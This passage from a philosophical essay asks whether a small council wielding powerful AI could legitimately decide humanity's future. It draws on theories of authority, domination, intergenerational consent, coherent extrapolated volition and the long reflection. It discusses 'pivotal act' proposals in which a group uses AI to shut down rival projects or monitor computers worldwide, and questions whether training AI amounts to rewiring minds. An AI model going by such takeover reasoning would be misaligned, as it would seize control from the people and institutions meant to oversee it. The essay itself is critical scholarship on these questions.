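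This could give the council real authority over some matters. If it had excellent advice, people might do better by following its rules on preventing pandemics or controlling dangerous weapons. But Raz's test applies separately to each person and each subject, so authority over pandemics would not give the council authority over religion. Raz also makes an exception where it matters more that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. A team of government psychologists might choose better friends for you than you would, but it could still be better to choose your own.

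Raz's theory depends more than the others on whether people's values would converge. If everyone had reason to want the same kind of future, the council could claim to be helping them all reach it. If people have reason to want different futures, no single plan could serve them all in this way, but the council could still help them avoid dangers that threaten all their plans.

Critics say that Raz's test counts some rulers as having authority when they plainly have none. In one example, George opposes the Nazis but agrees to run one of their chemical weapons factories, because he is so bad at the job that he will slow production. He acts better on his own reasons by following Nazi orders, yet it seems absurd to say that the Nazis therefore have authority over him. The philosopher Nathan Adams would add that an authority must be trustworthy and must recognise the responsibility that comes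 with its power. The council might meet those conditions, but it would need to give people good grounds for trusting it.

### Freedom from domination

Philip Pettit's theory is harder for the council to satisfy. He thinks people are unfree when someone else has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel and the slave could do nothing about it. A government can avoid dominating people only if they share equally in controlling it.

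The council's good intentions would not give it the right to choose for everyone. For that, it would have to accept courts that could overrule it and elections that could remove it, and then it would no longer be a small group choosing for everyone.

The council might instead write a permanent constitution and dissolve itself, so that nobody would be left to dominate anyone. But people would then live under rules they had not made and could not change. They would still have no control over the power that governed them, so the council would not have met Pettit's condition.

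### A choice that everyone likes

Suppose the council goes ahead anyway, and everyone ends up free, healthy and happy and says they would have chosen the same future. If legitimacy depends only on results, nobody has any reason to complain.

Simmons uses a similar case to argue that good results are not enough. He imagines a state that annexes part of another country against the inhabitants' will and then governs it justly. Many people feel that the annexation is still wrong, and Simmons attributes this to the lack of consent. His opponents reply that real annexations usually bring violence and injustice, which may influence how we judge the imaginary one.

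Anna Stilz agrees with Simmons that something is missing, but she doesn't think it is consent. She argues that people have an interest in living under institutions that reflect their own judgements and priorities. Without such institutions, much of a person's life can seem "hostile, threatening, and completely beyond one's grasp". On her view, the council might become legitimate later if people came to accept its institutions as their own. Their approval would do much less to make it legitimate if the council had produced that approval through propaganda or by designing people who would approve.

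The council might also have wronged people by putting them at risk. A drunk driver who gets his passengers home safely has still done something wrong, because he endangered them. If the council's plan had a 10 percent chance of ending in permanent tyranny, the council imposed that risk on billions of people who had not agreed to it. This complaint would not apply if the council had somehow known that the plan would succeed.

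Even then, people might reasonably mind that nobody asked them. If a surgeon removing your appendix also removed a harmless birthmark, you might be pleased with the result and still object that the decision was yours. People could make the same complaint if the council could have asked them and chose not to. It would be a small complaint if everything else had gone well, and many people would happily accept such a wrong in exchange for a safe and prosperous future.

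The case is a poor guide for anyone deciding whether to take power, because in imagining it we assume that the plan succeeds. Real councils have to decide before they know whether their plan will work, and those that end in disaster may have been just as confident as those that succeed.

### Acting in an emergency

The council would have a better case if it had to act quickly to prevent a catastrophe. Some philosophers think a state may rule people without their consent when this is necessary for an urgent moral purpose, such as saving them from violent chaos. Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter have asked whether undemocratic decisions can be legitimate when a threat to people's lives is enormous, the evidence about what to do is strong, and democratic institutions are failing to act. Peter argues that legitimacy doesn't depend only on respecting citizens' will, and gives climate change as an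 example of a threat that an elected government might fail to address.

Some AI safety researchers think AI could create such an emergency. They fear that even if one group builds a safe and very powerful AI, another will eventually build one that kills everyone. The first group might therefore have to carry out a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that moves humanity onto a safer path, such as using its AI to shut down every other project.

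In 2022 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares defended a limited version of this idea. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but he thinks that without one the task falls to whoever can prevent the disaster. He also thinks it would be wrong for this group to decide directly how the future should go. It should make the world safe and then hand over to some process that lets people's moral views develop. To show why no one's present values should be fixed, he asks us to imagine that the ancient Romans had made their morality permanent.

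This distinction between preventing a catastrophe and deciding the outcome is persuasive, because an emergency justifies only what is needed to end it. If a bus driver faints, a passenger may grab the wheel and stop the bus, but she may not then drive everyone to a destination she prefers.

In practice, emergency power may be hard to separate from permanent rule. To stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, a group might have to monitor powerful computers all over the world for years, which could give it enough control to stay in power permanently. The Roman Republic appointed dictators to deal with emergencies, usually for no more than six months, but Julius Caesar eventually became dictator for life.

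People also disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. Someone who cares most about preventing suffering might say that any future in which torture remains possible is catastrophic, and preventing such a future would mean deciding much about how everyone lives. The group would also have to choose which process to hand over to, and no process is neutral between all moral views. Soares's defenders reply that the group only has to avoid favouring its own values over other people's. That aim is more realistic, but the group would still have to make choices that others might reject.

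Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, argues that merely planning such an act does harm. A company that intended to shut down its competitors by force, for example by hacking their systems or destroying their hardware, would need employees willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. Other companies would fear it and might take more risks to get ahead. Its own employees might stop trusting one another, and once they had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

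Critch also finds a gap in the argument for acting alone. Even if the world must not allow other groups to build unsafe AI, it doesn't follow that the first group has to stop them itself. It could show its systems' capabilities to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and they could then help regulate the technology. Critch accepts that humanity should develop ways to disable dangerous AI hardware in an emergency, but he objects to AI companies planning to do this on their own.

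In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggests that many states and companies could each build part of a worldwide defence, such as a network of devices that would disable computers running rogue AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that this would also involve a great deal of force. He asked what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers, and said the proposal seemed less frightening only because it was vague. Others doubted that institutions such as the United Nations would act at all. Critch claims only that aiming for a shared effort is safer and more practical, not that these institutions will act.

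Yudkowsky is right that a shared effort could be coercive, but it would still have a better claim to legitimacy than one group acting alone, because more of the affected people would have some say and the participants could restrain one another. The case for acting alone depends on there being no time for a shared effort, and the people who would gain power are badly placed to judge that. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology leaders who say that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep humanity safe from it. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, objects that AI companies are already deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the public's consent. If a company helped to cause the emergency, it may have a duty to help end it, but being the only one able to do so doesn't give it a right to rule.

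Supporters of drastic action can reply that refusing to act also shapes the future. This is true, and people can be responsible for what they fail to prevent. If a bus driver faints, a passenger who stays in her seat affects where the bus goes, and she may be wrong to stay there. Her responsibility can justify stopping the bus, and even make it a duty, but affecting other people is not the same as ruling them, so it doesn't give her the right to choose their destination.

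### Whether to seek power oneself

Someone who expects other people's values to stay different from their own might conclude that they should try to gain as much power as possible. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* answers with a calculation. Suppose that people's values hardly converge and that you have one billionth of the world's power. The essay assumes that the future will then achieve one hundred-millionth of the value, by your standards, that it would have if you had all the power. If you spent your life seeking power and increased your share a hundredfold, that value would also increase a hundredfold, to one millionth. The gain would be

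0.000001 − 0.00000001 = 0.00000099,

or about one part in a million.

The essay compares this with what you could achieve if people's values would broadly converge. Suppose that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving and that, if it does, the future will achieve 10 percent of its possible value. Raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 would add

0.00001 × 0.10 = 0.000001,

which is also one part in a million. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a person who devoted their life to the problem could do more than this. It seems possible. If 10,000 people working together raised the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, each would on average have raised it by one part in 100,000. This is one reason why they advise people to act as if values would broadly converge rather than seek power.

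The comparison assumes that a given share of the possible value matters equally in both cases, which is debatable. The calculation also leaves out a problem with seeking power. Power is relative, so if everyone tried to increase their share a hundredfold and was equally good at it, nobody's share would change.

The calculation is much less reassuring for people who are already powerful. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that their conclusion may not hold for someone who could multiply their power enormously. A person with a 1 percent chance of controlling the whole world could expect to gain about 10,000 times as much, by their own standards, as the person in the example. The argument therefore works best for people with no realistic chance of ruling the world. The council of 51 would have almost no reason to hold back under this argument, so any reason would have to come from what it owes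 everyone else.

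## Future people and others who cannot be asked

Most of the people the council of 51 would choose for do not exist yet. Suppose the world's population stays at eight billion and people live for about 80 years. There would be 100 million births a year, or 100 trillion over the next million years. Even if everyone alive today voted for a plan that lasted that long, they would make up fewer than one in 10,000 of the people who lived under it.

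Future people cannot vote or consent, and the council could not simply guess what they would say. Its plan would affect who is born, so there is no fixed group whose answer it could try to predict. The plan might also shape what those people value, and so how they would answer.

### Power over later generations

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, described this problem in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that what people often call humanity's growing power over nature is power that some people gain and can use over others. The owners of aeroplanes, for example, can refuse to carry other people or can bomb them. Contraception gives the living power over the unborn, because it lets them decide who will exist.

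Each generation shapes the next and undoes some of what the previous one did. Lewis imagined a generation that had learned, through eugenics and a perfected psychology, to give its descendants whatever character it liked. It might also leave them wonderful machines, but it would already have decided how they would use them. In practice, a few hundred planners, whom Lewis called the Conditioners, would rule the billions who came later.

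Teachers have always tried to shape children, but Lewis thought they used to be bound by the morality they taught. He called this inherited morality the Tao, Chinese for "the Way", and believed the great civilisations broadly shared it. A Roman father who believed it was noble to die for one's country was telling his son what he took to be the truth. If he didn't believe it and only wanted brave soldiers, he was treating his son as a poultry-keeper treats young birds, raising him for purposes the boy knew nothing about.

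The Conditioners would see conscience as something they could manufacture, and would have to decide whether to keep producing it. Neither their sense of duty nor their concern for posterity could settle this, because they would also be deciding whether people should keep those feelings. Lewis concluded that their only remaining motive would be "I want", and that what they wanted would depend on such things as heredity, digestion and the weather. They would have no reason to prefer their kind impulses to their cruel ones, though he did not assume that they would be wicked.

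### Whether shaping people is tyranny

Lewis's point about generations doesn't depend on his view of morality. Even if the Conditioners had excellent values, a tiny number of people would still decide how everyone after them thinks. His claim that the Conditioners would follow only their impulses is more doubtful.

Carlsmith, who leans toward antirealism, answered Lewis's argument in a 2024 essay. He thinks people can see their values as products of nature and still hold them. A mother who learns how evolution produced her love for her children doesn't usually stop loving them. If the Conditioners asked themselves whether to make people love cruelty instead of joy, they could answer no, because they love joy and don't want a cruel world. Lewis would object that they were using their love of joy to justify itself. Carlsmith accepts this but sees no confusion in it, since an antirealist has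 to judge by what she cares about.

Carlsmith also complains that Lewis tries to frighten readers into moral realism. Even if shaping people would be tyranny in a world without objective values, that isn't evidence that objective values exist. If they don't exist, believing in them wouldn't help, because a tyrant who wrongly thinks he has a right to rule is still a tyrant. And even if they do exist, that wouldn't justify forcing people to accept them, just as Christians can believe that their religion is true and oppose the Inquisition.

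If there is no objective morality, Lewis's standard would condemn ordinary parents too. A small child has no settled values for her parents to consult. If they teach her to share, they are partly making her into someone who approves of sharing.

Carlsmith thinks Lewis confuses changing a person with deciding which person will exist. Suppose Alice cares only about making paperclips. It would be terrible to break into her house at night and rewire her brain so that she loved beauty. But suppose neither Alice nor Bob exists yet, and you can create only one of them. If you create Bob, who loves beauty and is glad to be alive, you haven't rewired anyone against their will. Carlsmith thinks Bob would also be free, even if you knew exactly what he would choose. If you learned that a powerful being had created you because it expected you to like your job, you would be just as free to quit as before.

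This is a good reply to the claim that Bob is a slave, but people can have free will and still be under someone's power. If Bob's maker can still rewire him, Bob is like Pettit's slave with a kind master. Carlsmith agrees that creating people can be tyrannical, and gives the example of a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime.

Carlsmith has no complete theory of how to influence other people's values properly. For people who already exist, he thinks it matters whether they agree to the influence, understand it and can refuse it. He also thinks the method matters, and is happy for someone to try to change his moral views with thought experiments but not by adjusting his neurons. Future people cannot consent or refuse in advance, so protecting them requires some other limit on what the living may do.

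### Whether one generation may bind the next

In a letter of September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson argued that no generation may leave its debts to the next. He thought it self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces but must not use it up. The dead have no rights over it. By his reasoning, if Louis XV and his generation had borrowed from Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry", later French people would not have to pay.

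Jefferson applied the same reasoning to laws. From a table of deaths, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He concluded that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years, rounding up. Enforcing one for longer was "an act of force, and not of right". He thought the next generation's power to repeal a law was not enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation often prevent a majority from getting its way.

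Madison replied in February 1790 with *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He feared that a constitution that kept expiring would never gain the respect that comes with age, and that people would fight over property whenever the laws protecting it lapsed. He also thought the dead could have a fair claim on the living. The dead leave improvements as well as debts, and some debts pay for things that benefit people not yet born, such as fighting off an invasion. He thought the burdens passed on should not exceed the benefits.

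Madison preferred the usual view that people tacitly accept old laws if they don't object to them. He argued that without an assumption like this, even majority rule would not bind young people when they came of age, because they had never agreed to it.

His reply works fairly well for a constitution that people can amend, but it would not justify a permanent one, because silence suggests agreement only if objecting might have made a difference. Jefferson's rule would fail in another way if the council could design its descendants, because the rule lets each generation write new laws but does not protect their minds. The council could let its constitution expire every 19 years and rely on people it had designed to vote it back in.

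In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Edmund Burke argued that the living may not do as they please with what they inherit. Partners in a pepper or coffee business can dissolve it whenever they like, but he thought only extreme necessity could justify dissolving the state. Because the state's aims take many generations to achieve, he saw it as a partnership that includes the dead and the unborn. Thomas Paine replied in *Rights of Man* (1791) that the Parliament of 1688 had no right to bind people of his own day, and he called "governing beyond the grave" a ridiculous and insolent tyranny.

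Burke's view leaves later generations less freedom than Jefferson's does, since they inherit duties they never accepted. But it would also restrict the council, because someone who permanently rewrites a partnership agreement while most of the partners are absent is not treating them as partners. The absent partners can't say what they want, however, so some of the living have to speak for them.

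### Giving everyone affected a say

Many theorists of democracy start from the all-affected principle, which Fung and Gray define as the view that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle for deciding who gets a vote, but its implications troubled him. A friend in Latin America had suggested, half seriously, that his people should be able to vote in American elections.

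The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts that conclusion and goes further in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), an argument he restated in *Democratically Binding* (2011). We can't give votes only to the people whom a decision actually affects, because we don't know who they are until the vote is over. For example, neighbours downstream of a proposed dam have a great deal at stake in the vote, even if the country votes against building it and they keep their water. Goodin therefore includes everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. That covers nearly everyone alive, so the ideal electorate would be the whole world.

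*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but objects that the principle then can't draw boundaries between electorates, which was its original purpose. The objection doesn't help the council, since its decision really would affect everyone.

Future people are affected too, but they can't vote before they exist, so Goodin calls them "ontologically disenfranchised". He considers appointing guardians for them, like those who act for young heirs. A good guardian has to know what is in someone's interests and be willing to put those interests first. Parents may manage this for their own children, but it is much harder to know what would be good for people 10,000 years from now. If the council appointed the guardians, it would also be choosing the people who are supposed to criticize its decisions.

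### People who owe their existence to the choice

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö denies that political decisions affect people in the distant future, in the ordinary sense of making them better or worse off. His argument in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* (2007) relies on the non-identity problem. Any major policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive children, and a child conceived a month later would be a different person. Derek Parfit thought that, after three centuries, nobody living in a community would have been born if it had chosen a different policy.

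Suppose we dispose of nuclear waste carelessly, and people several centuries from now have worse lives as a result. If we had been careful, those particular people would never have existed. Tännsjö argues that they have reason to be glad we were careless, as long as their lives are worth living. He still thinks the carelessness would be wrong, even though it would wrong no particular person.

He also asks what would happen if future people had representatives. Under policy A, there will be 10 billion very happy people. Under policy B, there will be 11 billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. Whichever policy we choose, the representatives of the people it creates will say they are pleased. We could give a vote to every possible person instead, but then the 11 billion would outvote the 10 billion.

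Votes could also be weighted by how much each person has at stake. If a very happy life counts for 100 and a life barely worth living counts for 1, policy A wins by 1,000 billion to 11 billion. But a third policy that created 1,100 billion lives barely worth living would beat A. Parfit used the name "the repugnant conclusion" for the view that such a population would be better.

Gustaf Arrhenius reaches a similar result in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, a collection edited by Bowman (2022). If "guardian angels" vote on behalf of future people, some versions of the all-affected principle turn into total utilitarianism, the view that we should create the greatest sum of wellbeing. So a council that tried to be neutral by giving future people representatives would have to take sides on how many people there should be. Tännsjö concludes that voters should try to find the morally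 right answer about the future instead of representing the people in it.

Owing your existence to someone's decision doesn't entitle them to do whatever they like to you afterwards, so future people could still have complaints against the council, even though the non-identity problem seems to rule such complaints out. A man whose parents met on a plantation may owe his existence to slavery, but the planter still wrongs him by keeping him as a slave. In the same way, a woman born under the council's constitution could be glad to be alive and still object to living under rules she can't change.

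### Those who cannot protest

Some beings will never be able to complain, even after they exist. Forethought points out that oppressed groups won much of their progress through persuasion, protest and strikes. People kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't do any of these things, so progress that depends on protest won't help them.

People who could have existed but never will can't protest or demand action either. Forethought calculates that the United States would now have more than a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. A total utilitarian might see the smaller population as an enormous loss.

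Digital minds could be even easier to overlook than chickens. A vet can recognise distress in a hen, but a company that built conscious software might be able to remove the signs of distress without removing the distress. If it built the happy servants that Forethought imagines, there would be no hidden suffering. We would still have to decide whether there is something wrong with happy servitude. Asking the minds would not settle the question, because their makers would have determined how they would answer.

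Carlsmith sees a related problem in how engineers now train AI systems, by adjusting the same network again and again. If a system developed its own values and came to matter morally partway through, further training might be more like rewiring Alice than creating Bob. He thinks rewiring someone can sometimes be justified, for example if the only way to stop a Nazi from killing five children were to shoot him with a dart that made him permanently kind. But that would not justify shooting the dart at someone peacefully stacking boxes of paperclips in her garden, or altering harmless AIs to make them ideal servants.

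Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg, also in Bowman's collection, ask whether AIs could join a democratic electorate. They argue that an AI would need both agency and "patiency", roughly the capacity to act and the capacity to be harmed or benefited, and they are not sure that any AI will ever have both. If one did, giving it a vote could cause another problem, because a company that could produce such AIs could produce enough of them to form a majority of voters.

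### Made-to-order approval

The council could likewise shape later generations of people to love the world it had made for them, and then truthfully report that everyone approved.

People's approval is informative only if they could have disapproved. If 95 percent of an airline's passengers say they are satisfied, that is a good sign because they would have complained about a bad flight. If the airline had drugged them so that they enjoyed everything, they would have said the same about a terrible flight. If the council designed people to approve, their approval would be just as uninformative.

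It would also come too late to authorise what the council had done. Consent permits someone to do what they would otherwise have no right to do, so people must be able to refuse it beforehand. Bob may be delighted that you created him, but he did not give you permission.

We can't dismiss people's approval just because someone else influenced it, though. Parents influence what their children value, and we still take those children's views seriously when they grow up. But children often reject what their parents taught them. Lewis was grateful for children's stubbornness because it had protected them from the theories of great educators such as John Locke, who wanted children to wear leaky shoes.

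A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested that Bob would be freer if he could understand that someone had chosen his values, and could reject them. This seems a reasonable condition for treating his approval as consent to what happens from then on. Later generations might meet it if they knew how the council had shaped them, could hear the case against its plan, and could change the plan if persuaded. But then the council could not make its plan permanent.

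The council would still have to decide how inclined later generations should be to question things. It could avoid that decision by leaving their values to chance and natural selection. Carlsmith doesn't think this would automatically be better, since smallpox and parasitic wasps are also products of nature. And if the council stepped back, other people with no better claim might try to shape those generations instead. Carlsmith grants that one advantage of chance is that it cannot dominate anyone. A child who gets her temperament by luck may wish she had a different one, but nobody has imposed it on her.

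## Postponing the choice or deriving it from everyone's considered wishes

The council of 51 could try to avoid choosing for everyone. It could have an AI work out what everyone would want on reflection and then carry that out. Or it could keep the world safe and postpone the biggest decisions until people had thought about them for much longer. Both ideas come from people who didn't trust their own values enough to make them permanent.

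### Acting on what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal the builders of the first superintelligent AI should give it. The usual suggestion was a short list of moral principles. He objected that humans have hundreds of drives, so an AI that followed such a list would override any the list left out. For example, it might keep everyone from harm by taking away their liberty. The list could also be wrong, as one written by slave owners in 1800 would have been.

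Yudkowsky's alternative starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better.

The AI would model the mind of every living person in as much detail as it needed. It would then predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing so because Steve is dangerous. If the AI saw that Fred's real motive was hatred, and that Fred believed hatred never justifies killing, it would not count Steve's death among Fred's wishes.

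Next, the AI would compare these predictions and act only where people's wishes agreed. It would consider how strong and settled a wish was as well as how many people held it, so a strong, settled wish held by 10 percent of people might cancel out a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. Yudkowsky also suggested that preventing something should take less agreement than making it happen. If our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

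Yudkowsky expected some agreement because people who wish everyone well want compatible things, while the wishes of two peoples who hate each other cancel out. If the doubts about convergence are right, the AI might still find little to act on. In that case, he wanted it to shut down safely rather than guess.

He meant all this only as a starting procedure. The AI could use it to work out what people would want instead, which might be a constitution, a different kind of AI or no AI at all.

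### What the programmers would still decide

Yudkowsky thought programmers had no right to a bigger say than anyone else. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were careful enough to fear their own mistakes, and asked what advice he could give them that they might accept. Neither side would agree to adopt the other's values, but each could advise the other to include all of humanity and to look for errors it couldn't yet see. If rival groups all planned to do this, they would also have less reason to fight over who built the AI.

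Yudkowsky admitted that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". The programmers would have to choose, for example, whose wishes to include. He would begin with the people alive today and let their predicted wishes decide whether to add chimpanzees, so the chimpanzees would have no say in that decision. Future people would count only to the extent that living people cared about them.

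Infants are a harder case, because nothing in the mind of a six-month-old aims at becoming an adult human. If the AI developed each infant's wishes separately, the result might horrify the parents. This is one reason Yudkowsky didn't want the AI to start by giving each person their own wish. He also argued that a collective decision could later grant everyone independence, but that people with guaranteed independence could never be brought back into a collective decision. Under his plan, libertarians would get independence only if everyone else's wiser selves agreed to it.

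The programmers would also have to decide how to compare wishes of different strengths. Suppose 60 people in 100 mildly want something and 10 strongly oppose it. If a strong wish counts five times as much as a mild one, the supporters win by 60 to 50. If it counts eight times as much, they lose by 80 to 60. The AI could try to work out which weighting people would prefer, but it would already need a weighting to combine their preferences. While writing the essay, Yudkowsky came to doubt that the starting procedure should contain fixed rules for compromise, because people might then have to compromise on how to remove them.

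In the most worrying case, 80 percent of people would still be selfish after this imagined growth. They might agree on a rule that let anyone do anything with their own computers, including creating and torturing conscious beings. They might also vote to exclude the other 20 percent. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" but refused to prevent it with a bill of rights. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also thought dictating the outcome would amount to taking over the world.

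As a safeguard, he considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could approve or reject it but not change it. Even a good judge might reject a good future. For example, an abolitionist from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have been glad that slavery was gone but disgusted by interracial marriage.

If the answer was no, the programmers could try something else, such as starting from an imaginary population of unusually nice people. Yudkowsky would allow them about three tries, which he calculated would give them only 1.6 bits of influence over the future (roughly the base-2 logarithm of 3). But the number of bits depends on how many options there are, not on how much they differ, so a single bit is enough to choose between freedom and tyranny.

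Even a perfect prediction of what people would want is not the same as their permission. Yudkowsky accepted this for dealings between humans. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's decision is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to serve Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thought an AI called for different precautions, because humans are bad at such predictions and too fond of interfering. This reasoning addresses the risk of error, but people could still object, like the patient with the birthmark, that nobody had asked them. Yudkowsky expected people to take over by direct vote once they were wise enough. Until then, they would depend on the AI's judgement of what their wiser selves would say.

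### Safety first, then reflection

Toby Ord and William MacAskill proposed a long reflection, in which people would do the thinking themselves. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing, then work out what is valuable, and only then take steps it couldn't reverse, such as settling other galaxies. In an interview quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill argued for caution because Aristotle, who was brilliant and cared deeply about ethics, still defended slavery. He concluded that we are probably making mistakes just as bad. He thought that AI systems could supply arguments, but that it would be reckless to tell them to find out what is right and do it.

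He imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another interview suggested perhaps a million years. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of its history as seven hours of an 80-year life. Ord suggested centuries or more. He compared the period to the Renaissance, since most of life would carry on as usual. He wanted only bold and possibly irreversible actions to wait, and would not ban even those outright, but might require a large supermajority for them.

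Wei Dai (2026), who writes about AI safety, doubts in *The Long (Self-)Correction* that people's main problem is a lack of time. People are, in Dai's view, bad at philosophy and unaware of how bad they are, fall for flattery and plausible arguments, and often use morality to compete for status. Dai thinks humanity would have to correct these flaws before it could safely build superintelligence, and that it might fail.

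Ord agreed with much of this in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction* and said he saw such correction as part of the long reflection. But Dai's view also challenges the order of Ord's steps. If people are this flawed, they may end the reflection too early out of overconfidence or get stuck with bad values during it, so they would not really be safe until they had mostly finished. Ord still thinks humanity should deal with its immediate dangers before it turns to reflection, but he grants that dividing the process into two separate stages is a simplification.

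### Who would enforce the wait

Hanson (2021) pointed out in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* that many small, connected choices can add up within a few decades to a large change that is too difficult to undo. Nobody voted on whether to build cities around cars, for example. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war and pandemics. People would also grow used to a static world of debate and might come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

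Ord called this a straw man. He said that he and MacAskill had proposed delaying only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, not stopping all new technology. He also doesn't want a formal structure for the reflection, since people made moral progress over the last three thousand years without one.

This is a good answer to the charge that a long reflection would freeze society. But if ordinary change continues, it will keep changing people's values, and some of the options the wait was supposed to protect will disappear anyway. Someone would also have to enforce the remaining bans everywhere, because one group that broke them could end the wait for everyone.

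Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, thinks the temptation to break them would be too strong. Whoever explored the galaxy first might gain so much that it would be selfishly rational to go early, and if everyone expected somebody to do so, they would have less reason to wait. He doubts that 500 generations would give up their own interests for people as distant as we are from the builders of the pyramids, and concludes that only authoritarian institutions could make them do so.

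Stocker also thinks the safety stage would require people to make the choices they were supposed to postpone. Ending the risk of nuclear war might take a world government or a single nuclear power, and either could be hard to undo.

But states have sometimes reduced a danger without a common ruler. In a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ord described how the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their nuclear bomber fleets. They could saw the planes in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see the pieces. Ord thinks people who have spent less than a day on the problem are too quick to say that nobody could verify a treaty on AI. The example is encouraging, but counting bombers from the air is easier than telling what a computer is doing.

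A much shorter reflection would be easier to enforce, and Stocker considers whether computers could shorten it by doing the thinking. He cites estimates that all the humans who ever lived have performed about 10³⁶ mental computations, and that a computer the size of a planet could perform 10⁴² every second, so it could match all human thought so far in a millionth of a second. But people could make many irreversible choices before anyone finished building it.

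### Viatopia and renewable agreements

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill now describes the goal more broadly as "viatopia", a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still see that a good education would help. Similarly, he thinks the members of a society can see that they would benefit from wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war, even if they disagree about where to go next. He would also want society to keep a wide range of options open and to debate in ways that let better arguments win. The long reflection is one possible viatopia, but there may be others, and with advanced AI the thinking might not take long.

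*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), the version MacAskill posted on a discussion forum, defines viatopia more exactly. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If such a future is worth 100, a society with a 60 percent chance of reaching 90 and a 40 percent chance of reaching 0 has an expected value of 54, so it qualifies.

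By this definition, a dictatorship could be a viatopia if the dictator was likely enough to choose well. MacAskill counts a society's whole history as part of the outcome, so someone can reject this conclusion by holding that no future imposed by a dictator could be nearly as good as possible. But then people have to agree on what makes a process acceptable before they can agree on what a viatopia is.

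David Mathers, who commented on the post, asked why we should be any better at describing viatopia than utopia. MacAskill's teenager analogy partly answers this, because it is easier to see the use of an education than to choose a career. Mathers also noticed that the essay didn't mention concentrated power. This is a serious gap, since wealth, technology and stability would be just as useful to a tyrant. Dai commented that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so it is hard to design a debate that the better ones will win.

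MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests how a society might reach viatopia in small steps. He hopes that a short period of reflection could lead to longer ones, much as a briefly secure government could use that time to secure itself for longer, until it reached "lock-in escape velocity". The country that leads in AI might pause development for a month. By the end, the people in charge might see that they needed another month, and then several more. Or that country might invite representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution for a world with AGI. If they ran out of time, they could adopt a temporary one for a year and then renegotiate.

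People could agree on a one-month pause much more easily than on a century-long one, and they could decide on each extension with the latest information. But the comparison with a government that entrenches itself is weaker than it seems, because rulers usually want to stay in power from the start, while people who begin a short pause may not come to want a longer one. One reader said that a constitution renewed for longer and longer periods could be a gradual form of lock-in. Another warned that people who want faster progress would oppose the first month because they would see it as the start of an indefinite ban.

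### Whether waiting is neutral

Waiting always leaves some arrangement in place, and the rules for ending the wait can matter more than anyone's opinion. Ord told Wiblin that he prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause. Development resumes automatically after a pause, but a moratorium continues until somebody makes a convincing case for resuming development.

Suppose that five powers decide each year whether to continue a ban, and each is equally likely to be for or against it, independently of the others. The chance that all five favour lifting it is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent, and the chance that all five favour extending it is the same. The ban will therefore stay in place about 97 percent of the time if lifting it requires unanimity, but end about 97 percent of the time if extending it does. Since the powers' opinions are the same in both cases, whoever wrote the rule has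 largely made the decision.

Choosing what humanity does first can also favour one moral view over another. People who care most about preventing suffering often hear that humanity should survive first and decide later, since its wiser descendants could still choose not to settle space. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, replies that this option is useful mainly if careful and compassionate people end up in control, and in that case most of the worst outcomes would already have been avoided. He expects most of the suffering to come from futures in which such people lose control. He therefore thinks that putting survival first already favours one moral view, though he agrees that the option to decide later has some value.

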